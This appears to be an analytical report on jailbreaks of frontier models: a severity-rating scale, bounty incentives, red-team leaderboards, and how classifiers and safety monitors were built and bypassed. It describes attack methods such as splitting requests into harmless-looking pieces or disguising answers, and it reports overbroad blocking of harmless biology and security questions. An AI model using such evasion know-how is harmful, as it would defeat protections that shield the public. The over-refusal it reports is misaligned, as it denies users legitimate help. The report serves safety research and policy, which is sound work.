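Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they depend on Fable, which now passes their security work to a weaker model. The Resilient Cyber post gives a first-hand example, in which Fable was asked to find research on jailbreaks and a classifier passed the question to Opus. Neither post measures how much the change has slowed defensive work. Anthropic said it would keep reducing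 the errors.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted more than a better classifier and insisted during the talks on guardrails that nobody could bypass. That same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's standards agency, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The department eventually accepted much less than officials had demanded. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which change or assurance had satisfied them.

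### A scale for the next dispute

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether the jailbreak was serious without an agreed definition of "serious". Anthropic then drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Mythos. It had published the scale, which has four axes, by 3 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on it.

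| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
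| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it private | Already public, or very easy to find |

The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores and uses the total to rate the jailbreak low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

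Raters may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another known one.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rules work together. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, its capability gain would have been high. Breadth would have been zero if the technique uncovered only that flaw. The other two scores would have been low for a technique that took a specialist months and stayed secret, and high for a prompt that anyone could copy from a forum. Raters would probably have raised even the secret technique's low rating, because they may do so for a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. If a model found Log4Shell today, capability gain would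 be zero and the rating would be CJS-0.

The same rules give two very different results for Amazon's report. The scores below are estimates, not official ratings.

| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On a less favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could do the same tasks | Above zero, if the wording also makes Fable find flaws that weaker models miss |
| Breadth | No score needed | Fairly high, because the technique worked on several flaws in different code |
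| Ease of weaponisation | No score needed | Middling, because the wording was simple but the test scripts took manual work |
| Discoverability | No score needed | Low while the report was private, and at the maximum once the press had printed the wording |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, by an amount that depends mostly on capability gain |

On the less favourable reading, raters might also have to consider Moussouris's argument that nobody can meaningfully fix this behaviour. She meant it as a reason to leave the model alone, but under Anthropic's rules, the lack of an early remedy is a reason for a higher rating. Anthropic had the new classifier ready in under three weeks, which would count against a higher rating.

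With the scale, Anthropic and the government would have known what to argue about, but they would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about the capability gain and the rest of the rating depends on that score. A rater who tests only the examples in a report can easily give a zero to a technique that would be dangerous on harder tasks. Requiring a few harder tests before anyone stops scoring would be safer.

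Measuring severity against existing tools also means that if a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable are rated less severe, even though Anthropic has fixed nothing. The lower rating fairly reflects what an attacker gains. But it lets each developer excuse its own failures by pointing to a rival's, and the first company to release a new ability with weak protection lowers the severity score for jailbreaks of every later model with that ability.

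The discoverability axis creates a different problem, because a jailbreak gets a higher severity level if its finder posts it on X than if they keep quiet. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, since a public jailbreak is more likely to be in use. But if developers also use the level to decide whose reports deserve attention or credit, they will reward people for publishing first.

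### Who should own the scale?

Anthropic's scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Resilient Cyber post draws on two decades of experience with CVSS. It supports a common language for jailbreaks but warns against treating a severity score as a measure of risk. CVSS doesn't consider whether criminals are using a flaw or can reach the affected computer. The US government recently stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now relies on a method that considers such circumstances.

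A jailbreak score can mislead in the same way. A technique that may do little damage when used on a shop's chatbot could be disastrous against an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's four axes don't include what the model has access to, so the business that deploys it would have to assess that. The Resilient Cyber author expects most businesses not to bother, as happened with CVSS.

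The post's other main criticism is that companies that maintain the scale for rating their own failures will have trouble persuading outsiders that the ratings are fair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that developers dispute the severity of what testers report, and a company could use its own scale to do this more systematically. Anthropic's draft usefully prevents the company from lowering a calculated level, but the company can still choose a low score for capability gain at the start.

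The Resilient Cyber author would like OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, to take over the work. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and the author discloses being a founding member of that effort. The other founding members come from government agencies and universities as well as from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Outsiders would have more say there than in a group of developers, though the developers would still take part.

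The industry has so far handled this work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's scale has wider backing than one company's draft, since its members also include Amazon and Meta. It would help prevent the outcome the Resilient Cyber author fears most, in which every developer and regulator has a separate scale, but it would not make the raters independent of the companies they rate.

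An independent rater could use the Forum's scale as well as a company can. The rater could be the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, or a government testing body. After June, though, a US agency would have to show that its ratings did not depend on a company's relationship with the White House.

### What developers and finders now have reason to do

Developers have learned that arguing about a jailbreak's severity while the model stays online can hurt them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order, which is officially voluntary. By then OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's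 request.

This pressure should make developers respond faster to serious jailbreaks, which would be an improvement on an automated reply. It also encourages them to block anything that might look bad in a report, even if it wouldn't help an attacker. Moussouris thinks every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters. She has no data on other companies, but the incentive is clear, because one successful jailbreak is much more visible to officials than the harmless requests a filter blocks.

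Having better safeguards than a rival may not be enough to keep a model online. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was one of two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's comparison of four that July. Yet it was the only one of the four that had been taken offline. Officials had focused on Fable because of its underlying capabilities. That is defensible, since a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, but nobody has written down how strong they must be, so developers have no clear standard to aim for.

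The legal basis for the order is uncertain too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet. A letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. Lutnick withdrew the controls twelve days later, so the next company to receive such an order will have little more guidance than Anthropic had.

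One good result is that more testing should happen before release. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them. Under the June executive order, developers can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak in that period, Anthropic could have trained its classifier without taking anything away from customers.

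The episode showed people who find jailbreaks that access to officials can matter more than the severity of the finding. Pliny's public claim drew a denial, while Amazon's chief executive brought the company's finding to the Treasury Secretary and the government acted a day later. A company that jailbreaks a rival's model could now hope to get the model withdrawn as well as embarrass its maker. No public evidence shows that any of the other five companies called officials for that reason, but their names and what they told officials are unknown.

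Developers may also become more reluctant to seek outside opinions on jailbreak reports. Anthropic showed this one to an independent expert, as critics of company-run grading usually ask, and some officials apparently held her politics against the company. Developers would be less likely to keep such reports to themselves if they and the government agreed on reviewers before a dispute arose.

The affair led Anthropic to open a programme on HackerOne where independent finders can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Unlike Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, the programme is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing.

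Finders can therefore earn money for a weapons-related jailbreak, usually without credit, but only credit for a cyber one. The open programme suits security firms and academics, who benefit from publishing. It offers much less to skilled freelancers, whose work on Fable would be unpaid. A criminal buyer might offer them a good price for a jailbreak that actually unlocked Mythos.

Anthropic had some reason not to pay for every reported jailbreak. By its own count, all those reported for Fable by the end of June were minor, and paying for each would have attracted hundreds more like them. Anthropic could avoid this by paying only for findings rated CJS-2 or higher. Someone else should then assign the ratings, because Anthropic would save money each time it gave a finding a low score for capability gain.

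## Do published jailbreaks make deployed models safer?

Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 less than three weeks after the Amazon report, so a jailbreak report can change a deployed model. But that report was private until the government acted on it. Many people competing to claim the first jailbreak publish their methods within days, and criminals can use those methods until the developer responds. Publication makes models safer overall only if the developer's improvements outweigh the harm criminals do in the meantime.

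### Three routes from a jailbreak to a safer model

| Route | What the developer does | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| A patch | Blocks the published technique | The technique soon stops working on the model it was published against |
| Better training data | Generates many variants of the jailbreak and trains the model or its classifiers on them | New attacks of the same kind also fail, including ones nobody has published |
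| A bigger budget | Spends more on safeguards because the publicity is embarrassing or alarming | Spending rises after bad publicity, and rises most at the companies that had most of it |

A patch may last only until somebody rewords the prompt. Better training data protects against a whole class of attacks, and a bigger budget can pay for defences against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. These longer-lasting benefits are harder to trace to any one publication.

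The evidence on whether companies patch published jailbreaks is mixed. FAR.AI's testers adapted published prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording, which suggests that patching is common. But an October 2024 attack, rebuilt by Fang and colleagues, still worked on most requests to GPT-5.1 about a year later. In 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, a regularly updated comparison, 492 of 1,385 exploits that researchers had already validated (36%) worked on GPT-5.4, and 465 (34%) worked on Grok 4.20. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, 18% of a somewhat larger set worked. None of these is its maker's latest model, and a developer may not think every exploit worth blocking. Even so, if companies patched known jailbreaks quickly and reliably, far fewer than a third should still work.

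### From ten minutes to seven hours

In the December 2025 talk, Davies compared how long experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to break two models released six months apart. They found a universal jailbreak for the first in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The team had still broken every model it tried.

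Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and a comparison of two models can't show much about the whole industry. Luck also matters a lot if each figure is a single timing. In that case, if testers find jailbreaks at random but at a steady average rate for each model, the true ratio between the models' average attack times could plausibly be anything from just over 1 to more than 1,000. However, Davies says that his team's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever defenders have made progress, so the same people with their old methods might have needed even longer than seven hours.

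The team broke the first model in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, so publication had not yet led that developer to fix the weakness. The second model took longer, so it must have resisted the attacks the team already had. Either patching or better training data could explain that resistance, and the timings aren't enough to tell which.

Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. His evidence includes a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were slightly harder to break, but the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, according to Davies' published summary. This makes it unlikely that intelligence is the main cause, though it doesn't prove that investment is. Better evidence comes from a single model that took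 five hours to break for biology requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because its intelligence was the same in both cases.

OpenAI's tests support the same conclusion. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in use, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors. On its own, it was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at handling severe biological requests safely (94.3% against 95.8%), although it refused far fewer harmless ones. GPT-5.6 was therefore harder to misuse mostly because of protections outside the model.

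### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such outside protection. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on an unguarded model. In further tests, the company found two kinds of attack that still got through. One splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless, and the other disguises the answer.

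Both worked partly because separate classifiers examined the request and the answer. Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads the two together, which more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but needed 50% more computing. To save money, the company put a much cheaper check in front of it, which reads signals the model already produces and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

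| | First classifiers | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got through | 4.4%, down from 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in the public challenge | None in over 1,700 hours |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% in a month of real use |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The figures for successful attacks aren't directly comparable, because the later testers made different attempts and Anthropic counted only high-risk vulnerabilities. The lack of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it looks. The February 2025 challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours, and if the new system were exactly as hard to break, testers would still have had a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The reductions in cost and needless refusals are more convincing. They matter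 for safety because a developer is more likely to keep a filter that costs little to run and rarely refuses harmless requests.

This is the clearest example of the second route. Anthropic redesigned its system against two broad kinds of attack instead of blocking particular prompts. But it says it found both kinds through its own adversarial testing, not from a public jailbreak.

Anthropic achieved the low refusal rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not match it when it released the more capable Fable 5. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. With an update on 7 August, it began passing about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Fable still doesn't answer professional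 questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so the extra safety still makes it less useful to many biologists.

### Four models under the same attacks

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so customers and regulators can't use the results to judge it against a competitor's. FAR.AI tried to test the leading models under the same conditions for a leaderboard it published on 29 July 2026.

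Timm and colleagues divided known techniques into 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, code and online forums. These can form more than 100 million different attacks. The testers chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tried them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, in three rounds:

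1. Every attack faced eight requests in each field. It went on to the next round in a field if it worked on at least half of them.
2. The surviving attacks faced 24 new requests in that field, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the field. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 designed by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
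|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of one person's attacks were universal in at least one field on Grok 4.5. The grading was fairly strict, since an answer had to comply, address the attacker's goal and contain enough of the harmful content on a checklist. FAR.AI's staff graded 600 answers themselves and found that the automatic graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the table probably understates the number of jailbreaks. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

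The costs need more careful interpretation than the counts because they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on what each developer charges. If two models had equally good safeguards, the one with cheaper access would look easier to break. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum. Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate might be as high as three or four in 1,000, so an attacker would probably have to pay for at least a few hundred attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, overstates one result by saying that $58 bought an attack that extracted harmful information in every field. The figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and none of the expert's attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

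Fable's refusals also partly explain its perfect score. When FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July, the model was still blocking most biology queries. The leaderboard doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would share first place. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends that companies publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts as well as how easily people bypass them. Publishing both would make a ranking like FAR.AI's much fairer.

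Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known or easily discovered combinations of the listed techniques in all five fields, and developers can do this with defences that competitors already use. These include:

- filters that check the request and the answer independently;
- monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers;
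- classifiers that read signals inside the model;
- training that stops users' instructions from overriding the developer's;
- tests that combine several attacks.

A model that fails the standard has a weakness that its developer could probably have fixed, but passing doesn't guarantee security, because the standard omits many attacks. Under the standard, safeguards should be "reasonable" and attacks should not "reliably" succeed, so a company could dispute a borderline result, but it could not plausibly dispute a result of 385 universal jailbreaks.

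### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held in one test and broke in others

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's report of a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol came out days after the leaderboard, which Gleave also helped produce. The two results are consistent, because FAR.AI had tried only 1,500 fixed attacks.

AISI had already broken the model before its release on 9 July, according to OpenAI. The two tests were very different.

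| | AISI, before release | FAR.AI, week of 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Several rounds, with OpenAI improving the system in between | Chosen in advance and never adapted |
| Access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and instant feedback from classifiers | The service that any paying developer can use |
| Tasks | Included long agentic work, such as finding flaws and developing exploits | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
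| Result | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | None |

The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. FAR.AI found none with its fixed attacks.

So GPT-5.6 Sol was well protected against people who reuse known tricks, but not against experts who study its defences. AISI's testers have access that criminals don't, which probably saves them a lot of time. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models. Experts may not always have to do this by hand, because AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces universal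 jailbreaks even against the strongest defences.

AISI's results also show the limits of patching. OpenAI improved its system after each round, but the testers still found universal jailbreaks in the next. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new training methods for the improvement. That would be a change from GPT-5.6, where most of the protection lay outside the model. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work, which is an easy and sensible way to make a patch last, since each new model could otherwise bring back an old weakness. The overview doesn't include success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is. Astra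 is also better at hacking than GPT-5.6, so a successful jailbreak could do more damage.

### Did outside attacks cause the improvement?

Nobody has run an experiment in which some jailbreaks stay secret and others don't, but comparisons between companies help to separate the possible causes.

Public knowledge of attacks was not enough to make every company defend against them. FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public material that all four companies could have read, but only two had defended their models against it. The other two did not need an outside expert to locate the problem, because the expert's attacks on their models succeeded mostly in the same fields as the random ones. SpaceXAI could therefore have found Grok 4.5's worst weaknesses with a cheap automated search before releasing it.

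Fear of embarrassment doesn't explain the pattern well either. Companies that mainly wanted to avoid bad headlines would protect their models best against the outputs that cause them, such as Molotov cocktail recipes and offensive remarks. In Davies's tests, the strongest protection was for biology, so people on Twitter can quickly post toxic output from a model that looks very robust in its developer's own documents.

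Regulation may have helped, but it can't easily explain the differences between companies. The makers of all four models had signed the safety chapter of the European code, yet only two of the models withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The companies' own rules seem to have mattered more. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, so its internal framework requires it to reduce the risk of severe harm. FAR.AI notes that Anthropic has deployed layered defences since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025, and it credits their results to more than a year of repeated improvement.

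Internal and privately arranged testing provides the most direct evidence, because the same source often describes both the attack and the repair. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one preserved nearly all of the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards switched on, it first succeeded in 10% of cases and, after further work, in none. Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch. These results come from the company being tested, and the 0% success rate applies only to that one attack. But they show a complete cycle of attack, repair and retest, which nearly every public claim to have broken a model first lacks.

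Published jailbreaks probably still contributed indirectly. They supplied many of the techniques that professional testers now combine, and some people who started as public jailbreakers went on to do paid testing. Nobody has measured how much they contributed in this way. A developer could help measure it by recording whether each fix began with a public post, a bounty report, a private tester or its own staff, and publishing the totals each year. Attackers would learn nothing useful from those figures.

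Bad publicity may have led SpaceXAI to make its models more secure. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, publishes a monthly index in which a higher score means a more secure model. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 entered the index at the bottom the next month, according to F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026). But Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with 93.31. The budget route would predict this improvement if the low rankings had embarrassed the company into spending more, but it could also reflect new government demands or work that had begun earlier.

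The index may be unreliable. It gives GPT-5.4 a score of 93.21, just behind Grok 4.7, while 0DIN rates GPT-5.4 the riskiest model it has tested. Vendors can evidently reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different attacks, so one vendor's score is not enough to conclude that Grok is now secure. FAR.AI has promised to test new models as they appear, and a rerun of its July attacks on Grok 4.7 would be better evidence.

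### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause is the strongest sign so far that weak safeguards can cost a developer money. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development.

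The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The release pause has no such date and ends when Anthropic considers its filters good enough. Outsiders have no agreed test for checking that decision.

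The pause gives Anthropic a strong reason to spend money on safeguards, because better filters now let it sell a new model to everyone sooner. But the pause doesn't show that published jailbreaks created that reason. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, though the company had lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks that summer over a private jailbreak report. A bounty winner or a hobbyist on X might have influenced the decision a little, but more capable models and government pressure are more likely causes.

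### Why some heavily attacked models stayed weak

Grok has attracted jailbreakers for years, and 0DIN ranks it as the most jailbroken model family of the past six months. If attacks automatically led to better defences, Grok should have been among the safest models by July 2026.

Published jailbreaks can go unfixed partly because companies disagree about what deserves a repair. Gleave says FAR.AI has reported what it considered a high-severity universal jailbreak and heard from one developer that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". Another developer treated the same kind of output as an emergency. A company can learn about a weakness from a published jailbreak, but someone there still has to decide that it matters and assign engineers to it.

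Google and SpaceXAI, the two companies with the weaker models, also exclude jailbreaks from their main reporting programmes, while Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreak reports. The companies that cared more about jailbreaks may have both paid for reports and built better defences. With only four companies to compare, that explanation is at least as likely as the bounties having made the difference.

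Lack of skill is a poor explanation, at least for biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were both notably harder to break in biology than in the other fields. SpaceXAI had improved Grok's biological safeguards since the previous version without making the model any safer in the other fields. A company that can strengthen safeguards for biology can probably strengthen them for explosives too.

### Why biology came first

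According to Gleave, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution, developers began with biology partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards need about a year of work to be ready for a real product. Biology also has a relatively clear boundary between harmless and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international conventions already list the agents used as weapons, so the sensitive part is how to make them, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses. Two of FAR.AI's expert reviewers often disagreed about whether a question in chemistry or explosives was harmful, which shows how hard it would be to train a classifier on such questions.

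Broad blocking is also easier to justify commercially in biology than in computer security. Few of Anthropic's customers need help with virology, so the company could block almost the whole subject and still sell Fable. When Gleave asked Fable how sake is fermented, a weaker model answered instead, which is annoying but rarely does much harm. Blocking computer security as broadly would be far more expensive, because coding agents bring in much of the company's revenue and malicious software can look very similar to ordinary system software.

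OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult tests, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI has accepted some inconvenience for customers in cybersecurity too. While it strengthens the system against attackers who adapt, its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Customers whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

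So the easy targets for people who compete to be first are mostly outside biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak in other areas may still reveal a real problem, such as a model helping someone stalk a former partner. Developers may be neglecting such harms because their risk policies don't cover them.

### What changes with open-weight models

None of the three routes works as well when anyone can download the model. The developer can't patch copies that people already have. It can use better training data for the next version, but the old one remains available. A larger budget helps only if the safeguards still work after users alter the model, and most don't. The classifiers that protect Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers, and a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave such classifiers out.

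Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI has tested every leading open-weight release, and Gleave says it has never needed more than a few hours to compromise one. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model therefore brings fewer benefits, but it probably also does less harm. A capable criminal can already remove the model's refusals by retraining it, so a jailbreak prompt adds little. The prompt matters more to people who can't retrain a model, and to businesses that run open-weight models behind their own chatbots.

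Weak safeguards on open-weight models also limit how much the public gains from better safeguards on closed ones. If Fable refuses a request, the user can try Grok, and if Grok refuses too, they can download an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. With the newer gap, even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay criminals' access to a given level of hacking ability by only about half a year. That delay is still useful, because defenders can use the same closed models to find and fix flaws in the meantime.

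A more durable approach would be to leave dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI did some of this for its open-weight models. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that retraining a model on the missing material might undo it. Gleave thinks developers avoid the method mainly because it affects the most expensive stage of training. Research on it would probably do more for open-weight safety than another published prompt, and FAR.AI can test it for about $100,000 per run on a small model or around $2 million on a much larger one.

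### Ranking models by price instead of crowning the first to break them

AISI has broken every model it has tried, so customers and regulators learn little from the news that somebody has jailbroken a new one. They need to know how much work it took and what the attacker got. FAR.AI's rough estimates of the work differed by more than a hundredfold across the four models.

A ranking could also benefit developers. In a race to be first, a company whose model resists jailbreaking for three weeks gets much the same headline as one whose model is jailbroken in three hours. On a leaderboard, the first company would look much better, and the second could see what its competitors had done differently. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use the results too, by requiring the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems or by concentrating their limited testing on the weakest models.

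However, a leaderboard built from known techniques doesn't encourage anyone to discover new ones. FAR.AI borrowed most of its building blocks from people who had published them earlier, many of whom presumably wanted the credit. If those people stopped looking, the leaderboard would gradually become a measure of resistance to obsolete attacks. Developers could also train their models on the listed techniques and improve their scores without making the models much safer against other attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which will require new discoveries.

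The two kinds of reward could work together. A finder could earn credit according to how far a new technique lowers the cost of breaking a model that had held up, whether or not anyone else had jailbroken it first. Finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for $2,000 would earn a good deal of credit, while breaking Grok 4.5 in July with a familiar trick would earn almost none. Testers would have to measure the cost the same way each time, penalize models that refuse harmless requests, and keep some attacks private so that developers couldn't prepare for the exact test.
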